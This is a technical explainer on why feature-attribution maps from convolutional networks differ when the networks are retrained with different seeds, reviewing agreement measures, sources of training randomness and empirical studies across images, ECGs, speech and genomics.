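# Why convolutional networks give different feature attributions when retrained, and what freezing layers does about it

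## Convolutional networks, attributions and the randomness of training

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly on images, that slides small grids of numbers over its input to detect local patterns and combines the results into a prediction such as "cat" or "dog". A feature attribution scores each feature of the input (for an image, usually each pixel) by how much it contributed to the prediction. A saliency map displays these scores as an image. People use these maps to check what a classifier relies on, and sometimes to learn about what the picture shows.

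Training a network involves random choices, which a computer generates from a number called the random seed. Two networks with the same design and training data but different seeds can be equally accurate and still give different saliency maps for the same photograph. Researchers disagree about where in the network this variation comes from and whether freezing some layers removes it or only hides it.

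### Filters, feature maps and layers

A filter, or kernel, is a small grid of weights. To apply a 3×3 filter, the computer lays it over a 3×3 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the nine products. Then it moves the filter one step and repeats. Take this filter and a strip of image that is dark on the left and bright on the right:

$$
\text{filter}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}
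\qquad
\text{image}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&8&8\\1&1&1&8&8\\1&1&1&8&8\end{pmatrix}
$$

At the far left, every pixel under the filter is 1, and the sum is 3 − 3 = 0. One step to the right, the filter's right-hand column covers the 8s, and the sum is 24 − 3 = 21. The next step gives 21 again. The output is therefore 0, 21, 21, which is zero on the flat area and large at the edge. The grid of such sums over a whole image is a feature map. An activation function is then applied to each number in the map. The most common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. An edge running from bright to dark would give −21, which the ReLU would replace with zero, so the edge would not show up in this map.

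A convolutional layer holds many filters and produces one feature map for each. The next layer's filters run over all of these maps, so they can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to textures and parts of objects. The weights are normally learned. Training starts from random values, passes labelled images through the network in small batches, and after each batch shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

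*Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)* (Leventi-Peetz and Östreich, 2022) describes a cat-and-dog classifier trained at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Its five convolutional layers have 32, 64, 128, 256 and 256 filters, each three pixels wide and high, and they turn a 180×180 colour photograph into 256 feature maps of 7×7 numbers. These layers are the backbone, the part of the network that turns the input into features. The head, which turns features into a prediction, is here a single layer that computes a probability from a weighted sum of the 12,544 numbers. The backbone contains nearly 99% of the network's 991,041 trainable values, though its first layer contains only 896.

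### Attribution methods

The simplest attribution is the input gradient. If $f_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ on image $x$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$S_i(x)=\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, take $f_c$ to be the raw score, before the network converts it into a probability, because the gradient of the probability fades to zero as the network becomes certain.

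Gradients have a blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have produced the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$, for images usually a black picture, and accumulates gradients along the straight line between the two:

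$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero over the rest. Its average is ½, so $x$ gets a score of 2 × ½ = 1, which is the entire change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.

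*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores features using a rule from cooperative game theory. A feature's score is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, across every order in which the features could be added. The computation needed for an exact score doubles with each additional feature (*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, 2024), and twenty image regions already give over a million combinations. Software therefore approximates the scores. Kernel SHAP samples combinations and needs only the model's outputs, while Deep SHAP works backwards through the layers.

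LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also needs only the model's outputs. It divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the patches' scores.

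Grad-CAM operates further inside the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, apply it to the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps still keep track of position but respond to whole parts of objects. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map, $y^c$ for the raw class score and $Z$ for the number of positions in a map. Then

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

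The method gives each map an importance $\alpha_k^c$, the gradient of the class score averaged over the map's positions. It then sums the maps, weighted by importance, and keeps only the positive part. The result is coarse; on the last layer of the cat-and-dog network, it would be a 7×7 grid stretched over the photograph.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. At each layer, LRP divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, roughly according to how much each contributed.

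| Method | What it uses | Own sampling randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Gradients through all the weights | No |
| Integrated Gradients | The same, at many points on a path | No |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps of one layer and the gradients reaching it | No |
| LRP | Weights and activations of every layer | No |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs only | Yes |
| LIME | Outputs only | Yes |

The last column matters for anyone comparing retrained networks, since LIME and Kernel SHAP can give two different maps for one unchanged network. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, showed this for LIME by changing only its random seed. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, ran each sampling method ten times on the same inputs. On networks that classify news texts, raising LIME's sample count from 25 to 300 cut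 the average distance between repeats from 0.047 to 0.012. They judged the default sample counts in Captum, a widely used library, too low for many of their models. But *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP almost perfectly repeatable on two small tabular datasets.

Retraining can change attributions even when the method ignores the weights, because a new seed generally leads to a different function, not just different weights for the same one. As Woerl and colleagues point out, even a method that treats the network as a black box inherits that difference. Ignoring the weights does help when two networks with different weights compute exactly the same function. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan showed that LRP can give different scores to two such networks, whereas gradients and Integrated Gradients cannot.

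### Three kinds of instability

In this report, instability means that the attributions change when the network is retrained, even though the image and the attribution method stay the same. Two other problems often go by similar names.

A single network can give notably different attribution maps for two nearly identical images. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) credits Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola with demonstrating this. Two attribution methods can also contradict each other about the same prediction by the same network. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) studied this partly through interviews with 25 data scientists.

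| | Network | Image | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instability across training runs | retrained | same | same |
| Instability under small input changes | same | slightly altered | same |
| Disagreement between methods | same | same | different |

A method that fixes one of these problems may not help with another. SmoothGrad averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image, which gives a visibly cleaner map, but Woerl and colleagues found that its maps still change from one training run to the next.

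### What differs between two training runs

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the usual sources of randomness in training. The starting weights are random, and so is the order of the training images, which determines the make-up of each batch. Augmentation randomly flips, crops or rotates the images. Dropout switches off random units at each training step. Seeds control all of these.

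Setting a random seed does not control the variation that comes from hardware arithmetic. Computers round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which it combines the pieces can vary. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), deep-learning software may also use a different algorithm for the same operation from one run to the next.

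These errors are tiny. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in a single operation. They then trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, varying one source of randomness at a time and training 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 10.7% of test images when only the starting weights varied, and on 10.5% when only the arithmetic varied. Changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent led to disagreement on 10.6%.

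The equality depends on training for long enough. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that after a single pass through the data, varying only one of starting weights, data order and augmentation produced 25–40% less variance in accuracy than varying all three. After 64 passes, varying the starting weights alone produced almost as much variance as varying all three. Both studies measured predictions, not attributions. Woerl and colleagues found that giving every run the same starting weights reduced the variation in gradient maps, but the maps still differed visibly in which parts of the image they highlighted.

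If any one source is enough, then only fixing all of them can make training repeatable, and this is what Leventi-Peetz and Östreich attempted. They seeded every random generator, including those for augmentation and dropout, and set the software's switches for deterministic arithmetic. On any one machine their cat-and-dog network then came out the same each time, weights and Grad-CAM maps included. Across machines it did not. After 90 passes through 2,000 training images, the network reached 84.9% accuracy on a GPU and 83.6% on an ordinary processor. They printed part of one first-layer filter from each:

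$$
\text{GPU}:\begin{pmatrix}-0.001&-0.089&-0.039\\0.069&0.079&-0.073\\-0.101&0.054&-0.110\end{pmatrix}
\quad
\text{processor}:\begin{pmatrix}-0.022&-0.115&-0.064\\0.066&0.077&-0.079\\-0.089&0.073&-0.100\end{pmatrix}
$$

Leventi-Peetz and Östreich call the two sets of weights completely different. That seems too strong for this filter. All nine weights have the same sign in both runs and none differs by more than 0.026, probably because both runs began from the same seeded values. The printed weights of the head differ far more, with the first being 0.020 on one machine and −0.137 on the other. A fragment of one filter is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that two runs diverge most in their first-layer filters.

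The maps also differed, but the comparison is imperfect because they explain different predictions. The GPU-trained network classified an image of a chow chow as "dog", while the CPU-trained one classified it as "cat". A second network, a small version of Xception, was repeatable only on CPUs; making it repeatable on a GPU required removing components that define the design. Two large pretrained networks gave the same class probabilities on every machine to about the fourth decimal place. Hardware differences matter during training, where they can grow over thousands of updates, but have very little effect when a trained network runs.

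Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, have now trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can reproduce each training step bit for bit on different kinds of hardware. They forced every sum into a fixed order, which slowed training, and replaced the random number generators, because these can produce different numbers from the same seed on different hardware. The two German machines may therefore have differed in their random numbers as well as their arithmetic.

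None of this makes attributions stable across seeds. Even if training is perfectly repeatable, so that seed 1001 always gives the same attribution map, seed 1002 may give a different one.

### Unconstrained, constrained, fixed and frozen

Much of the later argument turns on how free a filter's weights are, and four terms are easy to confuse.

In an ordinary, unconstrained filter, training can move each of the nine weights to any value. A constrained filter must keep to a family of shapes, and training adjusts only the few parameters that select one shape from that family. The usual example is the Gabor function, a pattern of parallel stripes that fades towards the edges. Its parameters set the angle, width and position of the stripes and the extent of the fading. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) included a network with a first layer of this kind in their retraining experiments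 in *Agree to Disagree*. Two runs can still end with different constrained filters because training still adjusts their parameters.

A designer sets the values of a fixed filter, such as the edge detector above, and training never changes them. A frozen layer also stays unchanged during the current training, but its weights usually come from earlier training, often on a different and larger dataset.

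Fixed and frozen layers behave identically during a run, but their weights come from different sources. A fixed filter contains no training randomness, while a frozen layer contains the randomness of the run that produced it. Every network built on the same frozen copy shares that randomness, so these networks may give similar attributions for an image but differ from networks whose backbone was trained from another seed.

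### Two purposes of an attribution

How much this matters depends on what the map is for. Woerl and colleagues distinguish two uses. One is to explain a particular classifier, for example to find out whether it is unfair or relies on leaked information. The other is to learn about the phenomenon behind the data, using the classifier only as a tool. Their example of the second use is a network that predicts the course of a tumour from tissue images. The researcher hopes the map will show which tissue features help predict that course.

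When attribution maps are used to explain a classifier, different maps from different training runs may all be correct. Watson and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that relied on a metal token in the X-ray, which identified the hospital and therefore the likely rate of disease. If a retrained copy relied on the lungs instead, its map should look different. If a method returned the same map for both, an auditor would miss the fact they most need, which is that the two copies rely on different features. However, an audit covers only the copy examined, so a hospital that retrains its model every year has to repeat the audit each time.

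Variation between runs is a defect when the goal is to learn about the phenomenon, because the tumour does not depend on the seed. Woerl and colleagues note that a map that changes with the seed need not be wrong, since each network may have found a real but partial clue, but at least some of the maps must be incomplete. Agreement between maps does not prove them right either, because every run could learn the same metal token, and the maps would then be stable but contain no information about pneumonia.

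## How much attributions differ between training runs

Attribution maps from two training runs of the same network can look nearly identical by one measure of agreement and mostly different by another, so the result of a comparison depends on which measure is chosen.

### Correlation, rank and overlap

Suppose two training runs give these scores to six regions of one image:

| Region | A | B | C | D | E | F |
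|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 20 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Run 2 | 20 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 1 |

Both runs put region A far ahead and region F last. They reverse the order of the four regions in between, whose scores are close together. Six common measures, all of which equal 1 for identical maps, give six different answers:

| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | The scores themselves | 0.99 |
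| Pearson correlation | The scores, after subtracting each map's average | 0.95 |
| Rank-biased overlap | The top one, top two, top three and so on, with more weight on the shorter lists | 0.83 |
| Spearman rank correlation | The ranks of the regions | 0.43 |
| Top-3 overlap | The share of the three highest regions that both runs have in common | 0.33 |
| Kendall's tau | Pairs of regions in the same order minus pairs in the opposite order, as a share of all pairs | 0.20 |

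Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching scores, divided by the lengths of the two maps:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},\qquad \lVert a\rVert=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

Rank-biased overlap needs a rule for how quickly the weights fall as the lists get longer. The value of 0.83 uses the rule in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Some studies replace the top-3 overlap with the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the example, it is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

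Large scores dominate cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, so these measures barely change when regions with middling scores change order. Rank correlations count every swap in rank, however small the difference in scores. That can be misleading for photographs, where most pixels may have scores close to zero and their order means little. Measuring the overlap between top-scoring pixels avoids this problem and is closer to how people read a map, but it counts a swap between nearly tied pixels at the cut-off as a real change.

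The measures also have different values for unrelated maps. Pearson correlation is about 0, but the two maps' top 20% of pixels have about 20% of their members in common. Cosine similarity is about 0 if the scores are random and equally likely to be positive or negative. If researchers first take absolute values, as they often do with gradients, two maps of Gaussian noise have a cosine similarity of about 0.64 because no entry is negative.

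### Signal-to-noise ratio

With many runs, there is an alternative to comparing pairs. For one image, take the average of each pixel's score over all runs, which gives a mean map $\mu$, and the standard deviation of each pixel's score, which gives a second map $\sigma$. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is

$$r=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}.$$

Woerl and colleagues report their retraining results in this form. A short calculation relates it to cosine similarity.

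Write the maps from two runs as $A=\mu+\varepsilon$ and $B=\mu+\varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are the runs' departures from the mean map. The departures average zero, and they are independent because the runs are. When the product $A\cdot B$ is multiplied out and averaged over runs, every term containing a departure therefore vanishes, leaving $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The average squared length of a single map keeps the noise, because a departure multiplied by itself does not average zero: it is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

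$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(A,B)]\approx\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma\rVert^2}=\frac{r^2}{1+r^2}.$$

The result is approximate because it replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages. The error is small when the variation is spread over many pixels, because all runs then give maps of about the same length.

At $r=0.59$, the formula gives a cosine similarity of 0.348/1.348, or about 0.26. The variation between runs is then 1.7 times as large as the part they share, so two maps of the same image are only weakly similar. At $r=2.36$, the formula gives 5.57/6.57, or about 0.85. An SNR of 1, where signal and noise are equally large, corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.5.

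### Telling two runs apart

Watson and colleagues measure how easily a simple classifier can identify which training run an attribution map came from. They chose this measure because they considered cosine similarity and root mean squared error unable to quantify small changes that might still be important.

The procedure starts by computing attribution maps for the same test images from two runs, $a$ and $b$, and labelling each map with its run. A logistic regression, which adds up the pixel scores with learned weights and applies a threshold, then learns to predict the label. Its accuracy $M_{ab}$ is 0.5 if it can only guess and 1 if it always succeeds. Separability-based consistency averages over the $\alpha$ pairs of runs:

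$$C=1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)}2\,\lvert M_{ab}-0.5\rvert .$$

In a trial, Watson and colleagues trained four convolutional networks, identical except for their seeds, on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Across the six pairs of networks, the classifier's accuracy on SHAP maps ranged from 0.973 to 0.979. An accuracy of 0.975 gives C = 1 − 2 × 0.475 = 0.05, which is close to the minimum. Standard statistical tests of whether two sets of scores come from the same distribution returned a p-value of zero for every pair of different runs, so they gave no way to compare the consistency of different architectures.

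C can be too sensitive, falling to 0 even when the maps from two runs look identical. Suppose two runs give exactly the same maps, except that the second run always adds 0.001 to one corner pixel that the first run always scores as zero. A classifier that puts a large weight on that pixel identifies the run every time, so M = 1 and C = 0. Yet if the first run's maps have length 1, the cosine similarity between matching maps is 0.9999995.

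The measure can also miss large differences, because the classifier isn't given the image each map belongs to. If the second run shuffled the first run's maps so that every image got another image's map, the two collections would be identical. The classifier would perform at chance and C would be 1, even though the explanation of every image had changed. A low C shows that two runs' maps differ systematically, but not that they differ by much. C is best read alongside a correlation or overlap for the same maps.

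### Heart recordings and chest X-rays

The most extensive recent test on convolutional networks used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained 90 networks, each with 22 convolutional layers, on more than 870,000 recordings, each reduced to one representative heartbeat. They trained ten networks for each of nine yes-or-no diagnoses, using a different random initialisation each time. The networks were accurate, with an average area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

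One study applied twelve attribution methods and computed the Pearson correlation between maps of the same heartbeat from networks with different initialisations. For most methods, the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a form of gradient map, had the lowest average, at 0.29, and SmoothGrad had the highest, at 0.82. The cosine formula, applied to maps with their averages subtracted, converts these two correlations to signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) of roughly 0.64 and 2.1. Plain Grad-CAM had the widest spread, with a standard deviation of 0.39, so its maps agreed closely in some cases and hardly at all in others.

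The correlation varied much less between diagnoses than between methods. Averaged over methods, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 depending on the diagnosis. Arends and colleagues had expected better agreement for normal heart rhythm, since few parts of the heartbeat should matter for recognising it, but the correlation was only 0.57.

SmoothGrad's high agreement between runs may come partly from the shape of the heartbeat and the design of the network, which are the same in every run. When Arends and colleagues replaced all the weights of one trained network with random values, its SmoothGrad maps still correlated somewhat with the originals. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the maps also picked out data that the networks needed. Altering the 30% of data points that SmoothGrad scored highest reduced the AUROC to about 0.50, a larger drop than for any other method. Altering the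 points that Grad-CAM scored highest only reduced it to 0.92.

Fewer retraining tests have used chest X-rays, even though saliency maps are common there. Watson and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network, to detect edema (a build-up of fluid) in 77,483 X-rays. Its SHAP maps had a consistency of 0.33 between seeds, which corresponds to a classifier identifying which run a map came from about 83% of the time. Watson and colleagues also overlaid the differences between two training variations on three X-rays. Some differences were over the lungs and heart, where a doctor would look, and others were in the background. Three images are too few to establish how common each kind is, and the consistency score does not measure the size or location of a difference.

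### Speech, molecules and genes

Results from other kinds of network, such as transformers, help show whether the problem is specific to convolutional networks. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025), Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues fine-tuned the speech model wav2vec2 with nine seeds, giving 36 pairs of runs. The model has convolutional layers followed by a transformer. The researchers kept the convolutional layers frozen, so the runs differed only in the transformer and the head. The tasks were to identify the speaker, the speaker's gender, and the intent of a spoken command, and accuracy was at least 99% on all three.

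The measure was the overlap between the 20% of input features that each run scored highest. Most combinations of task, method and input type gave an overlap below 0.6, compared with 0.2 expected by chance. LIME was barely above chance in most cases. Integrated Gradients was generally the most consistent. Its overlap reached about 0.7 for gender when it was applied to the output of the frozen convolutional layers, but varied widely between pairs of runs. So attributions can differ substantially even when every run has the same convolutional filters and starts from the same pretrained transformer.

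Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, studied fully connected networks, which have no convolutional filters. The networks used measurements of proteins and metabolites (smaller molecules) to classify cell samples as infected with influenza or not. Each training step used the whole dataset, so the order of the data could not vary. The ten runs in each setting differed only in their starting weights and dropout.

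Even the metabolites with the best average SHAP rank sometimes dropped from the top 1% to the middle of the list. Others ranked low in most runs but high in a few. A researcher who trained only one network could easily pick one of these as an important molecule.

The unstable lists were still useful for prediction. In a related experiment, Claborne and colleagues trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on only the 10% of molecules that a network ranked highest. It classified the held-out infection data perfectly in half to three-quarters of the runs, depending on how the original network combined its inputs. This may be because many molecules carry overlapping information about infection, so networks can rely on different ones and do equally well.

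When a dataset is very small, the seed may affect feature selection more than the data does. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) examined corals under heat stress. In vertical federated learning, several parties train a model together, each holding different measurements of the same samples. Each party used gradients to select the features it would contribute. On an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, selections from different seeds scored between 0.00 and 0.06. Selections from the same seed but different training samples scored between 0.13 and 0.30, so the starting weights influenced the selection more than the choice of samples did. Selections made with a t-test, which statistically compares two groups, scored 1.00 across seeds because a t-test doesn't use a seed.

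In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) trained ten fully connected networks to predict height from over half a million genetic variants, using data from about 300,000 people. For each network, they scored each variant by averaging the absolute value of its attribution over about 33,000 people who were not in the training data. The standard deviation of a variant's score across the ten networks, divided by its mean, had a median over all variants of between 0.38 and 0.46, depending on the attribution method.

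This relative standard deviation is the inverse of an SNR for a single feature, so the medians correspond to SNRs of about 2.2 to 2.6. These are higher than any method achieved on ECGs, but the comparison is biased in favor of the genomic networks. Averaging over thousands of people removes variation that affects individuals, and taking absolute values hides changes of sign, so a variant's score could stay the same even if its attribution switched from positive to negative between runs.

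The most stable methods also differ between the two studies. SmoothGrad gave the most consistent ECG maps by a wide margin. In the genomic networks, it made plain gradients slightly less consistent (their relative standard deviation rose from 0.38 to 0.41) and Integrated Gradients slightly more consistent (from 0.46 to 0.43). A method's stability on one kind of data therefore doesn't reliably predict its stability on another.

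### Coarser maps and whole datasets

The most favourable results come from studies that compare image regions instead of pixels and whole datasets instead of single images. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, developed OSCAR, a method for detecting whether a classifier relies on a misleading clue. In one test, they trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. Nearly all the blond people in the training data were women and nearly all the others were men, which encouraged the network to rely on signs of gender.

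OSCAR starts with an attribution map for each test image, made with Grad-CAM by default. It divides the map into blocks, averages the scores within each block, and ranks the blocks from most to least important. It then takes each block's median rank over all 1,000 test images to get one list of ranks for the whole network. Achara and colleagues made such lists for the hair classifier, a second hair classifier trained on more balanced data, and a network trained to recognise gender. If the first classifier's list resembles the gender network's list more than the balanced classifier's list can explain, the first classifier is probably using gender as a clue.

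Achara and colleagues retrained all three networks from several seeds, and the correlations between the lists hardly changed. This held for two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, and they also repeated the analysis on a transformer with 100 seeds. Results were mixed for two other convolutional networks. VGG16 gave more stable results with LRP than with Grad-CAM, while MobileNetV3-Large gave more stable results with Grad-CAM.

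They attribute the stability partly to the blocks, which smooth out noise in individual pixels. If the noise in neighbouring pixels were independent and the underlying score were constant across a block, averaging 256 pixels would divide the noise by 16. This would raise an SNR of 0.59 to 9.4 and the expected cosine similarity from 0.26 to 0.99. Real noise is rarely independent between neighbours, so the actual gain is smaller.

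Taking the median over 1,000 similarly aligned faces probably did more than the blocks to keep the Grad-CAM results stable. ResNet50's last layer divides a 224×224 image into a 7×7 grid, so each Grad-CAM score already covers 32×32 pixels, which is larger than a block. The networks also all started from the same pretrained weights, so they had more in common than networks trained from scratch would. OSCAR's correlations summarise the whole test set, so the map of any one face could still change after retraining even if the correlations don't.

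In the speech experiments, Shen and colleagues also pooled their scores, first over 20-millisecond frames and then over whole words, but the agreement between runs did not improve. Pooling can only remove variation that cancels out among neighbouring scores. If one network relies on the first word of a command and another on the last, their word scores will still differ after pooling.

For the intent tasks, where the answer depends on particular words, altering whole words in the recording and measuring the effect on the output gave much higher agreement than pooling fine-grained scores. For recognising a speaker or their gender, where clues are spread over the whole recording, Shen and colleagues found no combination of method and input that was consistently reliable. Coarser units, such as whole words, seem to work best when they match the evidence the task depends on.

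Conclusions about attribution methods can also be more stable than the maps themselves. *CASE* (2025) compared methods by class sensitivity, which is how much a map changes when the method explains a different class for the same image. The methods kept a consistent order when a DenseNet-201 was retrained from five seeds on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A researcher who wants to know which method is most class-sensitive may therefore need fewer runs than one who wants to interpret the map for a particular photograph.

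### Separating the model from the explainer

SHAP's own sampling can also change an explanation, so Hwang and colleagues separated its effect from that of retraining by using two seeds, one for training the model and one for choosing which records SHAP draws from the data to fill in the features it treats as absent. They measured how much the explainer varies by changing only the sampling seed, and how much the model varies by retraining it with the sampling seed fixed. Each set of five runs gives ten pairs of explanations to compare for every test case.

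They applied this to tables of financial, medical and census data, using decision trees and neural networks but no convolutional networks. On the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 records, retraining generally changed the explanations more than resampling did. Resampling changed them more on the two large datasets, with about 45,000 records each. This is plausibly because a small dataset leaves more room for different models to fit it equally well. SHAP also samples combinations of features, and the second seed does not fully control that sampling, so some of the variation that appears to come from the model may come from the explainer.

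The size of the difference again depended on how it was measured. In one test, Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on an unchanged neural network that predicted whether borrowers would fall seriously behind on payments. The three highest-scoring features changed in 49% of comparisons, and the single highest in 43%. But the Euclidean distance between the explanations, which measures how far the scores moved, almost never exceeded the level the researchers set for randomly generated explanations. The scores were close enough that small changes could reorder them.

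Drawing 1,600 records instead of 100 reduced the share of comparisons with a changed top three from 49% to 19%. Replacing the random sample with 100 representative points, found by grouping similar records, removed most of the variation between reruns. However, on the same borrower data, the top three features then differed from those computed with the full training data in 78–90% of comparisons, depending on the model. The explanations had become repeatable mainly because SHAP was now computing a slightly different quantity in the same way each time.

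In the speech experiments, Shen and colleagues compared LIME's scores only between separately fine-tuned models, so some of the very low agreement between them may come from LIME's own random sampling. Running LIME several times on the same model would show how much. Integrated Gradients has no sampling randomness, so its disagreement between training runs must come from the models.

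## The view that the learned filters are the source

The learned filters are the obvious candidate for why a network's attribution maps change when it is retrained. Training from different starting values may produce different sets of filters that separate the classes equally well. For example, a handwritten 7 differs from a 1 in its top bar and usually in the slant of its stem. One run might learn filters that detect the bar and another might learn filters that detect the slant, and both could classify nearly every digit correctly. Their attribution maps would then highlight different strokes.

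The arithmetic of gradients gives this idea some support. Let $z_{k,p}$ be the output of first-layer filter $k$ at position $p$, before the activation function. Let $w_k^{(p)}$ be an image-sized grid that holds the filter's weights at position $p$ and zeros everywhere else. By the chain rule,

$$S(x)=\sum_k\sum_p \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial z_{k,p}}\,w_k^{(p)} .$$

A gradient map is therefore a sum of copies of the first-layer filters, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on all the later layers. Two runs with different filters produce maps made from different components, but the coefficients can also differ. Much of the dispute is about whether the filters or the coefficients vary more between runs.

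Cohen, Lo and Ding (2016), in *RandomOut*, gave evidence that a filter's starting values affect what it becomes, a dependence they called a "filter lottery". They trained a version of the Inception-V3 network for 28×28 images, without batch normalisation (a component that steadies training), and it failed to train in 26% of runs when only the seed varied. During training, they gave new random weights to filters that had little influence on the error, which raised accuracy by a median of 3.3%. Some filters had evidently started with values that kept them from becoming useful. But these runs differed in how well they worked, whereas the puzzle about attributions concerns runs that work equally well.

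### The retraining experiments of 2021

The main experimental support comes from Watson and colleagues, who retrained networks with the same design, changing only things that should not matter to the task, such as the random seed and the order of the training data. They computed SHAP maps for each run and scored them with separability-based consistency, which is close to 0 when a simple classifier can tell the runs apart and close to 1 when it can't. The DenseNet-121 was trained on chest X-rays and the other four networks on MNIST digits. The right-hand column shows each score as the classifier's average accuracy at identifying the run.

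| Model | Consistency of SHAP maps | Accuracy at guessing the run |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.067 | 97% |
| Convolutional network | 0.065 | 97% |
| Smaller convolutional network | 0.025 | 99% |
| ResNet18 | 0 | 100% |
| DenseNet-121, pretrained | 0.333 | 83% |
| Support vector machine | 0.944 | 53% |

A multilayer perceptron has only fully connected layers, so each of its units has a separate weight for every pixel and no filter slides over the image. ResNet18 is an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that let signals skip layers. A support vector machine is an older kind of classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between classes. Watson and colleagues report consistency scores of 0 and 0.168 for Integrated Gradients, so the low consistency is not limited to SHAP.

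They then checked which layers of the convolutional network differed between runs. The convolutional layers differed, while the final fully connected layer was similar. Since Integrated Gradients uses the network's weights, the attributions seem to differ because each run learns its own filters, even though the last layer turns them into the same answers.

### What the layer comparison can and cannot show

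The comparison used SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) designed for layers whose units have no natural correspondence. It compares activations rather than weights. Both networks process the same images, and each unit's outputs on those images form a list of numbers. A singular value decomposition then reduces each layer to the few combinations of units that account for 99% of the variation. Canonical correlation analysis finds the pair of combinations, one from each network, that correlates most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on. The SVCCA score is the average of these correlations.

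Suppose a layer has two units, which output $a$ and $b$ in one run and $a+b$ and $a-b$ in another. No unit in one run matches a unit in the other, but adding and subtracting recovers each pair from the other, so SVCCA gives a score of 1. Raghu and colleagues found something like this when they trained two small fully connected networks from different starting weights. The most active units in the two networks looked quite different, but the directions SVCCA extracted were almost identical.

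SVCCA ignores reordering and rescaling of the filters, so the low scores of the convolutional layers are more informative than a plain comparison of weights would be. The agreement of the final layer is much less informative, because its outputs are the class scores, and two networks that both recognise digits well must produce similar scores whatever their earlier layers compute.

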